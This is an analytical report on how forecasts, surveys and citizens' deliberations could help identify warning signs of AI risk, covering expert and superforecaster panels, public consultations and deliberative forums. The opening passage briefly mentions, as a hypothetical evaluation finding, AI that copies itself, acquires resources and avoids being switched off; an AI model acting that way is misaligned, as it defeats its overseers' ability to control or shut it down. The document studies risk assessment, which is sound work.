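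That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a warning sign will end the argument, but the project found one sign that both sides accepted. Both groups said they would become more worried if an independent body such as METR concluded that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics thought there was only a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Because they wrote this down in advance, they would find it harder to explain the finding away later. An organiser could ask citizens or companies to make the same kind of commitment.

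### How a change of format moved the public's estimate

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public about extinction. They put the risk from AI by 2100 at 2%, between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Their answers looked sensible at first, and Karger wondered whether the experts had been necessary.

The researchers then showed the same people a list of events with known low probabilities and asked again. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to one in 30 million. The estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to one in 15 million.

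The figure of one in 30 million is not reliable evidence of what people believed. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number left. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" and picked whatever figure the survey offered for it. At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the same thing on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected the effect to be smaller for them, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That sounds plausible, but even a much smaller effect could still change their estimates by a factor of a hundred.

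An official using such a survey to decide whether a risk exceeds 1% could get either answer by choosing the format. So a threshold rule for rare events shouldn't take its probability from a quick survey of the public. The same respondents might do better with questions about more likely outcomes, because everyday experience gives people some sense of what 30% or 70% means.

### A panel that answers every month

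The tournament asked for forecasts once, and AI has changed a great deal since. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends the same people a new survey about every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the first three rounds, or "waves". The panel had 339 experts:

- 76 computer scientists
- 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
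- 68 economists
- 119 people who work on AI policy

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. The institute recruited most of the public sample from people who had worked hard on its earlier studies. It then looked for more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended with high school, because too few had answered. It weighted the answers to match the US population in age, gender, race, income, education and party. Weighting can correct for having too few older Republicans, but not for having only people who are willing to fill in long surveys about AI.

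The groups also differed in effort and pay. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median superforecaster 90. The standard payments were $8 for the public, about $167 for experts and about $83 for superforecasters, with extra prizes for accuracy.

On most questions, the public expected less from AI than the experts did. The median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, passing the experts' figure more than four years early, though their forecast was closer than the public's.

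Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's low forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared people who had been accurate in earlier studies with people who had been inaccurate, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other. A lack of information is a more likely cause, though the data can't confirm it.

The forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, on the other hand, rarely differed by a statistically significant amount. Individual experts disagreed strongly, though. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or greatly helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Inviting several professions therefore won't by itself give an organiser a variety of forecasts. It would be better to ask people for their forecasts first and then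 choose some who disagree.

### When AI will finish a day's work

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included two questions about METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives each group's median forecasts of the horizon at the end of 2026 and of the year by which it would reach eight hours. The last column is a rough calculation of how long each doubling would take after 2026, placing each date in the middle of its year and treating the two medians as if one person had given both.

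| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 1.3 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2.8 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.4 years |

METR has measured the horizon doubling every four to seven months, so all three groups were predicting a sharp slowdown. The public's two answers are particularly inconsistent, because they imply that the horizon would double in the remaining eight months of 2026 and then take more than seven years to double again. The first answer seems to continue the recent trend, while the second may reflect a general feeling that a machine able to do a full day's work is still far away.

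The early version of Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the public's forecast on the first question while the survey was still open. METR added it to its results on 8 May, with a horizon of about 3.1 hours. That was still the record in METR's October file, so the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for the end of the year may turn out close to the official figure. But METR couldn't find an upper limit for the newer Mythos 5's horizon, and a forecast can look accurate because the test doesn't have enough hard tasks.

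In 2022 the superforecasters were much more sceptical about AI than the experts, but in 2026 they expected the eight-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts did. Their answers also rose the most on a repeated question about AI's impact by 2040, which uses a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average answer rose by 0.39 points, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. Superforecasters seem to have learned from their misses, or at least to have moved in the direction that events suggested. If so, an organiser should care more about who revises their views when the evidence changes than about which group was ahead last time.

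### A question about other people's answers

Some forecasts are hard to use because of how the question was worded. In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid futures for AI and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best description of what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid future was 23%. Murphy and colleagues at first reported this predicted share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

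A share of a panel is not a probability. Suppose Dana thinks that rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it comes, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average expectation for the share is

$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 26\%$$

so she would answer 26% while believing 20%. Even that depends on how the organisers score her. If they penalise the square of her error, 26% is her best answer. If they penalise the plain size of the error, her best answer is 10%, because that is the share she expects to see in the likelier case.

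Working backwards is no easier. An answer of 23% could come from several different beliefs about AI, depending on how far the respondent trusts the panel:

| Share expected to say "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share expected to say it if progress is not rapid | Belief in rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |

Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey. Some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake affected one question out of 18 and did not change the main findings, but that question came closest to asking whether transformative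 AI is near.

The organisers had a good reason for the odd wording. In 2030 people may well disagree about whether progress has been rapid, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score, but anyone can count the panel's votes. A better survey would ask separately for the respondent's own probability of rapid progress, the share of the panel that would say "rapid" if progress were rapid, and the share that would say so if it were not. Researchers could score one of the two shares in 2030 and would still know what respondents had believed about AI.

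The answer options also caused problems. Even the slow future included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so respondents who expected less than that had to choose "slow" along with people who expected much more. The researchers also dropped a question about AI in schools because many people misunderstood it. If careful professionals can confuse a probability with a share of votes, organisers should test such questions on a few dozen people before putting them to the public, and ask those people to explain their answers in their own words.

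### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In the most recent comparison of forecasters, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) looked back over 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen.

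Todd, who is also a LEAP panelist, scored their own forecasts along with everyone else's. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, and AI reached 40% a year before that date. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. For three of Todd's formal forecasts, the result fell within the range they had given. The other two forecasts were much too low.

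The ranking of the groups is less certain than these examples suggest. Todd chose which predictions to include, and most concern test scores and revenue, where growth has been fastest. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on GDP or employment. Most of the company leaders' boldest predictions, such as the loss of whole categories of jobs, can't be judged yet. Someone who forecast only AI's effects on society could have been more accurate than others by predicting very little change.

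Respondents to another survey also forecast AI's test scores more accurately than its effects. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly its own readers. Half of them expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. According to Epoch AI, their median forecast for the FrontierMath test was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on three of the four other tests. But they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

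The survey also asked about company thresholds. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that language models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. A similar question about AI's power to persuade people could not be resolved, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. Forecasts about a company's threshold can't provide reliable early warning if the company can remove the threshold.

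The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that a December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

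These researchers belong to the group that now mostly decides what counts as a warning sign, and they expected to wait 30 years for results that began to arrive within two. A committee of AI researchers might therefore have left a major mathematical discovery off its list of things to prepare for, because it seemed decades away. The public's forecasts were even further off on nearly every question with a known answer.

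The company leaders' good record complicates the case for moving decisions out of companies. They see unreleased models, which probably helps them predict what the next ones will do. They also raise money by promising rapid progress, and those promises would have been wrong if progress had been slower. Their forecasts are worth collecting to estimate how soon transformative AI will arrive, but not to decide how much risk is acceptable.

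### Why voters can forecast elections

Ordinary people have forecast elections well. If you ask voters who they think will win, rather than whom they will vote for, their pooled answers are often accurate. Murphy and colleagues cite studies of political forecasting by Sjöberg (2009) and Murr (2011) among their evidence that combining many people's predictions works.

Elections suit this method because each voter knows something about how friends, relatives and colleagues intend to vote, and a survey combines thousands of these small samples. Some voters live among supporters of one party and some among supporters of the other, so many of their errors cancel. Voters also decide the result they are forecasting. They have watched earlier elections, the choice is between a few known candidates, and the date is usually close.

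Most forecasts about AI have none of these advantages. A bookkeeper's neighbours can't tell her how the next model will do on FrontierMath. She probably learned what she knows about AI research from the same news reports as everybody else, so averaging their forecasts won't remove the errors they share. On FrontierMath, the median forecasts from the public and from experts were both too low, and combining the two groups' forecasts would have given a worse result than using the experts' alone.

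Some questions about AI are more like an election. Whether small firms will stop hiring junior bookkeepers next year depends on decisions in thousands of offices, and the people who work there can anticipate some of them. A survey could ask each of them what will happen in their own office and add up the answers. That would use what people know instead of asking them to guess about a country they mostly see through the news, as LEAP did when it asked the public what share of American working hours AI will assist in 2030.

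### What the public samples didn't get

All these comparisons are seriously limited as evidence of how a citizens' assembly would perform, because they mostly tested people who answered alone and fairly quickly. The tournament's experts and superforecasters had months of discussion, but the public sample didn't take part in it. The gap of 1.82 standard deviations therefore reflects both differences between the groups and differences in how the organisers treated them, and nobody can separate the two.

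The same problem affects *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares the forecasts of language models with those of people. It surveyed 500 members of the public. It gave 39 superforecasters nine days, and halfway through let them see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss every question. If the superforecasters do better, the discussion may be partly responsible.

LEAP is a partial exception, because all respondents received some background and past figures with each question. An assembly would get much more than this, and the figures can mislead. For the question about working hours, respondents saw that AI assisted with about 2% of hours in late 2024. A later version of the paper behind that estimate gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Anyone who expected the share to grow fivefold would have forecast about 10%, when the revised figure implies about 20%. An assembly would depend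 on its briefing in the same way, and its members would be less likely than an economist to notice an error.

Some evidence suggests that laypeople could improve. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger pointed to earlier forecasting tournaments in which ordinary people were as accurate as experts, or more accurate, in some fields. But those people forecast over months or years and learned how their earlier predictions had turned out. An assembly that meets for a few weekends gets no such feedback.

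It is also unclear how discussion would affect their estimates. The tournament's participants hardly changed their minds in four months, perhaps because many had held their views for years. Randomly chosen citizens would have weaker opinions and would probably change their estimates more. Such changes may mean little, since one list of rare events moved the median in the public survey on extinction by a factor of 600,000. If a panel's estimate doubles after a weekend of talks, the organisers can't tell from the change alone whether the members learned something or followed the most confident speaker.

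A fair test would not be very difficult. An organiser could draw a few hundred people by lot and give half of them a briefing and moderated discussions, while the other half answered the same survey alone. Both halves would forecast outcomes that will be known within a year, such as when METR's time horizon will next double or how many bookkeeping jobs there will be in their region. The organiser would have to publish the questions beforehand and compare both halves' forecasts with those of the experts and with a simple continuation of the trend. If the briefed half did no better than the trend, the assembly could leave forecasting to others and spend its time on how to respond to the forecasts.

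## Surveys and online consultations on what to watch for

Organisers can use surveys and online consultations to ask people what worries them about AI and what it has already done to their jobs. People may know this even if they can't predict when AI will do a full day's work. These methods help mainly with the first two of the six tasks, choosing which outcomes to worry about and proposing indicators. They are fast enough to keep up with AI, but the answers depend heavily on whom the organisers ask and how they word the questions.

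### Ranking the risks in 2023

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the closest thing so far to a public search for warning signs. Over two weeks in June 2023, the project, an American nonprofit, asked 1,000 people which risks of language models they wanted measured. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant it would attend a discussion and respond to the results, but it didn't promise to act on them.

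Participants completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure when it came to "making AI safe for the public". A website showed them two endings at a time, and they chose the one they preferred. They could also add endings for others to vote on. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 endings, and participants wrote the other 44. An ending's score reflects how often it won, so a score of 67 means it won roughly two out of three contests.

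| What participants wanted to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|
| **Five highest** | |
| People understand how AI works and don't over-rely on it | 67 |
| There is enough regulation | 66 |
| AI can check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
| AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about what it does | 63 |
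| **Five lowest** | |
| People don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or partners | 37 |
| The model repeats what its user will agree with | 37 |
| Governments regulate AI like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI can speak as freely as people can | 33 |
| AI runs wild without regulation | 20 |

Participants wrote all five of the highest-ranked statements. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of that would have been about 0.3%, so letting people add statements clearly changed the result. But the added statements didn't reveal much that experts had overlooked. OpenAI had already discussed overreliance in its GPT-4 documentation in March 2023, and misinformation and hate speech were familiar from social media.

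The format also favours statements that are too vague to build a test from, such as the wish for AI that helps people, which hardly anyone would vote against. The organisers concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, because the categories of oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores. Those scores may partly result from asking people to choose between two statements at a time. Suppose Ana fears scams and Ben fears losing his job. Each would probably choose "enough regulation" over the other's fear, so regulation would win even if both cared most about a specific risk.

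The finding about overreliance is weaker than its first place suggests. The winning statement combined two wishes, and the votes can't show which one people liked. When the organisers grouped the statements into 15 categories, "understanding" came second, while "cognitive impact", the category for which they suggested overreliance tests, came twelfth. Much of the detail about overreliance came from a later discussion between OpenAI and six participants. The organisers chose them from volunteers after short conversations to check that they were serious. One compared AI to satellite navigation, which had stopped people from memorising routes, and said she could see herself becoming dependent on AI.

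One of the low scores is impossible to interpret because the statement about agreeing with users, as printed in the report, is probably missing a "not". If voters saw the same wording, they may have rejected it because they disliked flattering chatbots, not because they thought flattery was unimportant.

Emotional attachment to chatbots later became a serious concern. By 2026, 27% of American adults who use the internet had social interactions with language models, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026). The 2023 participants may have thought other dangers were worse, but ChatGPT was only about half a year old when they voted, and few people had used chatbots as companions. Organisers would have to repeat the ranking to capture concerns that arise from later experience.

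### What became of the proposals

The Collective Intelligence Project made six proposals to AI companies and researchers:

- monitor the effects of AI after release
- create tests for overreliance
- show that companies enforce their rules on acceptable use
- share data on how people use AI
- explain AI in plain language
- set up lasting forums for public input

The first two come closest to producing indicators. Statements about checking for harm after release had ranked 22nd and 33rd out of 136. For overreliance, researchers could measure how often people believe a false claim from a chatbot, compared with the same claim from a person. They could also study whether people lose skills over several years. The report offered indicators but didn't say what level of reliance would be too high.

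In reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. Developers have since begun to measure a related problem, emotional reliance. OpenAI discussed it as a risk in its documentation for GPT-4o in August 2024. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude for support and companionship. *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes the study's methods. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts.

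This sequence doesn't show that the 2023 exercise had any influence. OpenAI knew about overreliance before the vote, and voters ranked emotional attachment near the bottom. People can also bring ideas from one organization to another. Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, later moved to Anthropic and led its interviews with 81,000 users. Her move is a possible route of influence, but it isn't evidence that a particular vote changed a particular test.

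The Collective Intelligence Project makes larger claims for its later work. Its *Democracy and AI* (2025) lists Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes among those that used its results to "shape evaluation agendas". The report also credits the project's evaluations with influencing model tuning and release planning, but it doesn't name a model or a decision that changed. A developer could show whether the results had this influence by publishing which public concern led to which test.

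The project has also turned public views into tests. In 2025 about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped it define political bias in AI. The result was 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with more than 70% agreement across the political groups. Anyone can give these prompts to a new model and compare its score with the previous model's, so the score serves as an indicator. In October 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project described a similar test on free expression, built with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India.

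### Public principles and OpenAI's grants

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes another experiment, in 2023, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for AI behaviour from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, the model's answers were less biased than those of the standard model, whose principles Anthropic had written itself.

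So members of the public can supply instructions that work in practice. The experiment didn't test whether they can spot a danger early, because participants were asked how a model should behave, not what might go wrong. Anthropic also didn't make the procedure permanent. A small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

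OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme, also from 2023, paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme and now wants a worldwide consultation on AI, complains that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

### What 81,000 users had noticed

Anthropic ran a far larger exercise over one week in December 2025. It invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The AI asked participants a fixed set of questions about their hopes and fears and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%), and loss of human autonomy (22%). About 7% mentioned extinction or uncontrollable AI.

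People's accounts of what they had already seen are more useful for identifying warning signs than this ranking. About 17% of interviewees discussed the danger that AI weakens people's ability to think, and nearly half of those had seen it themselves. Teachers and other educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average interviewee to have seen it, presumably in their students. Only 4% of tradespeople, who often use AI to learn by choice, had seen it. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliable answers. These answers suggest that schools would be a good place to check whether students have stopped doing their own work, which a laboratory test of a model can't reveal.

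Interviewees' concerns also differed by region. Western Europeans mentioned surveillance and privacy unusually often (17%), and North Americans mentioned gaps in governance (18%). In East Asia, 7% mentioned surveillance and privacy and 12% mentioned gaps in governance, while 18% worried about weaker thinking and 13% about a loss of meaning. A list of dangers written in Washington or Brussels might therefore give too little weight to AI's effects on how its users think and whether they find life meaningful.

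People may also worry about something without experiencing it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that 56% were worried about becoming dependent on AI for their thinking. It then asked respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those who were worried expected significant disruption, compared with a third of those who weren't. Overall, roughly a quarter of the population expected it. Repeating the disruption question every year would track dependence better than repeating the worry question, since worry could rise after a single alarming news story.

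### Users, lists and leading questions

People who use Claude are not typical of the public. Two-thirds of the interviewees had a positive view of AI. In a recent Pew Research Center survey, only 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI, 52% were more concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys and found that the wording changed the percentages, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

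Americans are not typical of the world either. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). So the interviewees may be cheerful both because of where they live and because they use Claude. Anthropic also asked them about their hopes before their fears, which could have made them more positive.

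How much AI users differ from the public depends on the question. In Anthropic's American survey, 70% of people who never use AI worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. But the heaviest users were about as likely as everyone else to say the government should be involved in AI (74% compared with 71%). A company that consults only its customers might therefore measure support for government involvement accurately but underestimate how many people worry about job losses.

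The format of the question can matter even more than who answers it. Anthropic's two studies took place within weeks of each other:

| Who answered | How the question worked | Concerned about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude users in North America | Open question about ways AI could go wrong | 25% |
| Americans who use AI daily at work | List of 20 harms | 54% |
| All Americans surveyed | List of 20 harms | 64% |

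The first two groups both consist of AI users, though they aren't identical. The results differ much more between the open question and the list than between users and everyone. A list reminds people of dangers they wouldn't have mentioned. Anthropic also counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". An open question is better for discovering what people already have in mind, while a list is better for comparing known dangers, provided the organisers haven't left out an important one.

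Organisers can exclude views at any stage of a consultation. In the 2023 ranking, the organisers removed statements they thought nobody could act on. One of their examples is the view that humanity shouldn't be "dabbling in AI" at all. The rule kept the results practical, but it also meant that view could not win. The opening phrase, about "making AI safe for the public", implied that someone would build AI and could make it safe. Organisers who want to know whether people reject a technology have to include rejection as an option.

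The information that comes with a question can also push people in one direction. *Radar Pulse*, which the consultancy FGS Global wrote to help companies influence the debate about AI, found that 37% of respondents (46% in the United States) became more positive about AI after learning about its practical benefits. Unfavourable facts might change their answers back. A quick survey can't show which view people would hold after hearing both sides and having time to think.

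### How global a worldwide sample is

The Collective Intelligence Project surveys roughly 1,000 people around the world about every two months in its Global Dialogues. The August 2026 round asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they saw AI's role in democracy. Regular rounds can pick up experiences that didn't exist in 2023. *How the World Lives with AI*, the project's summary of the 2025 rounds, reports that 67% of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month and that one in seven knew someone whose contact with AI had distorted their sense of reality.

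If organisers repeated that last question in the same words, a sharp rise could be a warning sign. Psychiatrists would still have to investigate whether the harm itself was becoming more common, because several participants may know about the same person, and news reports could change what people regard as a distorted sense of reality.

The project calls its participants a "representative sample of the globe". Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how close they come to that. Let *pᵢ* be the share of the sample in group *i* and *qᵢ* that group's share of the world's population. Their index is

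$$GRI = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If 70% of a sample live in cities but only 50% of the population do, the index is 0.8, because a fifth of the sample would have to change groups to match the population. The Global Dialogues score 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent. For combinations of country, gender and age, the average is only 0.34, so about 66% of the sample would have to change groups.

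Some of this is unavoidable, because even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score only 0.79 with about 2,700 groups to represent. Some large academic surveys score below 0.22 because they cover few countries. Weighting can correct an imbalance, but it makes the results less precise. In the city example, 1,000 weighted answers would be about as precise as 840 from a balanced sample. Weighting can't supply the views of a group with no participants, and the index doesn't show whether people who answer online surveys think like their neighbours who don't answer them.

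A worldwide sample of 1,000 people can therefore show that many people turn to AI for comfort, but it is a poor basis for saying what older women in one country fear. Companies also shouldn't use it to claim that the world approves of a threshold.

### When AI models summarise the answers

Anthropic's researchers designed the study. Claude conducted the 80,508 interviews, too many for anyone to read in a reasonable time, and sorted the answers into categories. The company's own product therefore determined what counted as a complaint, including complaints about itself. Claude also helped to choose the quotations, which the researchers reviewed before publication.

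The results depend on how the model sorts the answers. In replies to the question about fears, 27% of interviewees were concerned about unreliability. The figure rises to 37% when the count includes anyone who discussed the problem substantively at any point in the interview. Both figures may be correct, but a reader who sees only one can't tell how much the definition mattered.

AI models can also distort what they summarise. *Democracy and AI* describes language models as fragile and prone to bias when used as judges, and recommends using several different models and checking their verdicts against evidence. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with a survey of people in 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and they tended to reflect less moral diversity than exists worldwide. A summary by such a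 model might make a worldwide consultation look more unanimous than it was.

This is a particular problem for warning signs, because the most important report may be a rare one. Suppose 100 of 80,000 interviewees describe a new kind of harm. A summary of the main themes would almost certainly omit it. If the organisers use the model to search for that harm, it might find 90 of the 100 cases and wrongly flag 1% of the other interviews. They would then have 889 flagged interviews, of which only 90 were real cases. Publishing the 889 as a count would exaggerate the harm almost ninefold, but a few people could read them all in a week or two. AI is more useful here for selecting interviews for people to read than for summarising or counting them.

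The model can only search for a harm that someone has thought of, so the organisers should also read a random sample of interviews and any that fit none of the categories. Publishing the answers, with names and other identifying details removed, would let outsiders look for harms the organisers didn't consider. The Collective Intelligence Project does this with its Global Dialogues data.

People make mistakes in summaries too, and published data help to catch them. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of participants trusted chatbots more than elected representatives, while 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives. *Democracy and AI*, from the same organisation, gives the second figure as 58%, which would make this a majority view. That is almost certainly a slip, because the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*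 puts the figure at 38% and adds that it has held steady in every round.

Some researchers want AI models to predict how people would answer. Agnew, the project's research director, describes tests of how accurately these "digital twins" reproduce the views of different groups, using the Global Dialogues as the standard. A good twin could help organisers test a questionnaire before sending it out. But it couldn't replace a teacher who has noticed a change in her students' essays this term, because the model has no information about that change until she tells someone.

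## What happened when citizens deliberated on future technologies and AI

A teacher can tell an interviewer that her students' essays have changed, but interviewers rarely ask her to weigh this against other people's concerns or decide what to do about it. People can discuss such questions in deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies. Companies, universities and one American county have held these on AI, mostly to learn how people want it to behave or be used today. Participants in two older exercises looked further ahead, and although neither exercise was about AI, both come closer to the search for warning signs.

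### Citizens describe a future and experts translate it

CIVISTI was a European project that looked for new research topics by asking citizens what kind of future they wanted. It covered Austria, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Malta and the Flemish part of Belgium, and it had four steps:

1. In May or June 2009, citizens' panels in each country discussed their long-term hopes, needs and concerns. About 175 people took part and wrote 69 visions of a desirable future.
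2. The organisers drew up criteria for turning these visions into topics for research.
3. Experts and interest groups applied the criteria and proposed priorities for research programmes.
4. The citizens' panels checked the proposals, ranked them and could add to them.

This reverses the order of Cremer and Whittlestone's method, and the last step lets the citizens object if experts misinterpret their ideas. Suppose a panel describes a town where old people can stay at home because their neighbours have time to help, and experts turn this into a programme for care robots. The citizens can then say that they wanted help from neighbours.

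People's wishes for the future can help identify warning signs. Sotoudeh and Gudowsky write in *CIVISTI* that the visions include people's fears as well as their hopes. An organiser could therefore ask each panel what would first show that its town was losing the future it wants. For the old people, that might be the share who go a week without a visitor. CIVISTI's four steps didn't include this question.

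The project's influence is unclear. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the results were intended for the research programme that later became Horizon 2020, but this doesn't show that they changed any funding. The method did spread, and Sotoudeh and Gudowsky report uses at European, national and local level.

A much larger European project also started from citizens' visions. Fraunhofer ISI's *Citizen and Multi-Actor Consultation on Horizon 2020 (CIMULACT)* describes workshops in which more than 1,000 citizens from 30 countries wrote 179 visions. A conference of citizens and experts and an online survey of 3,400 people then helped reduce these to 23 research proposals. Researchers compared some of the proposals with expert reports on the same topics and found considerable differences in direction and focus. This suggests that starting with citizens changes the proposals,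 but it doesn't show that it improves them. The differences also can't be attributed to the citizens alone, because many other people worked on the visions after the workshops.

### Lay groups and NASA's asteroids

In 2014 NASA had to choose between two ways of bringing asteroid material into orbit around the moon, where astronauts could study it. Under Option A, a spacecraft would capture a whole asteroid about 10 metres across. Under Option B, it would pick up a boulder from the surface of an asteroid roughly ten times as large. NASA asked a network of universities, science museums and policy groups to find out what ordinary people thought.

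*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) describes the two one-day forums that followed, with 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. Participants sat at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator. In each of four sessions they watched a short video, discussed the options, put questions to NASA's experts and voted. Overall, 88% wanted telescopes in space to look for dangerous asteroids, and 76% preferred Option B. They thought it would give NASA more control over the choice of asteroid and be more useful for defending the Earth.

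The session on deflecting asteroids came closest to setting a threshold. The organisers described an approaching object, such as one able to destroy life on the planet, with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in 20 years. They then raised the chance to 50%, or moved the impact to 50 to 100 years away. In each case participants chose a response, including evacuation and other civil defence, ramming the object, a nuclear explosion, or nothing. Over ten scenarios they chose the nuclear explosion most often, but many accepted it only when a continent or the whole planet was at serious risk, and some refused it even then.

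The organisers supplied the probability, so participants only had to say what they would do if it was right, which is the part of the work that theory gives to citizens. In principle, their answers can show how they weigh the two kinds of mistake. Suppose the participants at one table would pay for a mission at a 10% chance of impact but not at 1%. By the rule *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*), they think a miss is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A simpler set of scenarios could produce such a figure, but NASA's votes can't do so directly, because people were choosing among several methods and some objected to nuclear weapons whatever the odds.

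NASA chose Option B. Lindley Johnson, the agency's planetary defence officer, would not call the forums the deciding factor but thought public support was "definitely maybe what pushed it over the threshold" (Farooque and Kessler, 2023, *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*). Kessler, who ran the programme at NASA, says the results were not among the formal criteria, but the agency's leaders asked for a summary of them before deciding. Johnson had expected the public to prefer B, so the forums may have given NASA more confidence in a choice that some of its staff already favoured.

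### What people were asked about AI

Meta has run several deliberative polls with Stanford University. James Fishkin of Stanford developed the format in the late 1980s, and according to Democracy Technologies, organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024) covers an October 2023 forum in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the principles that should guide how chatbots deal with users.

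About 60% of the participants had used ChatGPT before. Where users and non-users disagreed, the non-users were generally more cautious. For example, they were much less willing to let a chatbot be offensive. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that the two groups had mostly moved closer together after the discussions.

That is encouraging for a question about how a chatbot should behave, because everybody has to live with the same answer, but it would be less reassuring for a forecast. If people move towards the group's average and the average doesn't change, the group is no closer to the truth and has lost some of its variety of views. Organisers looking for dangers should therefore keep the answers people gave before the discussion as well as the final ones.

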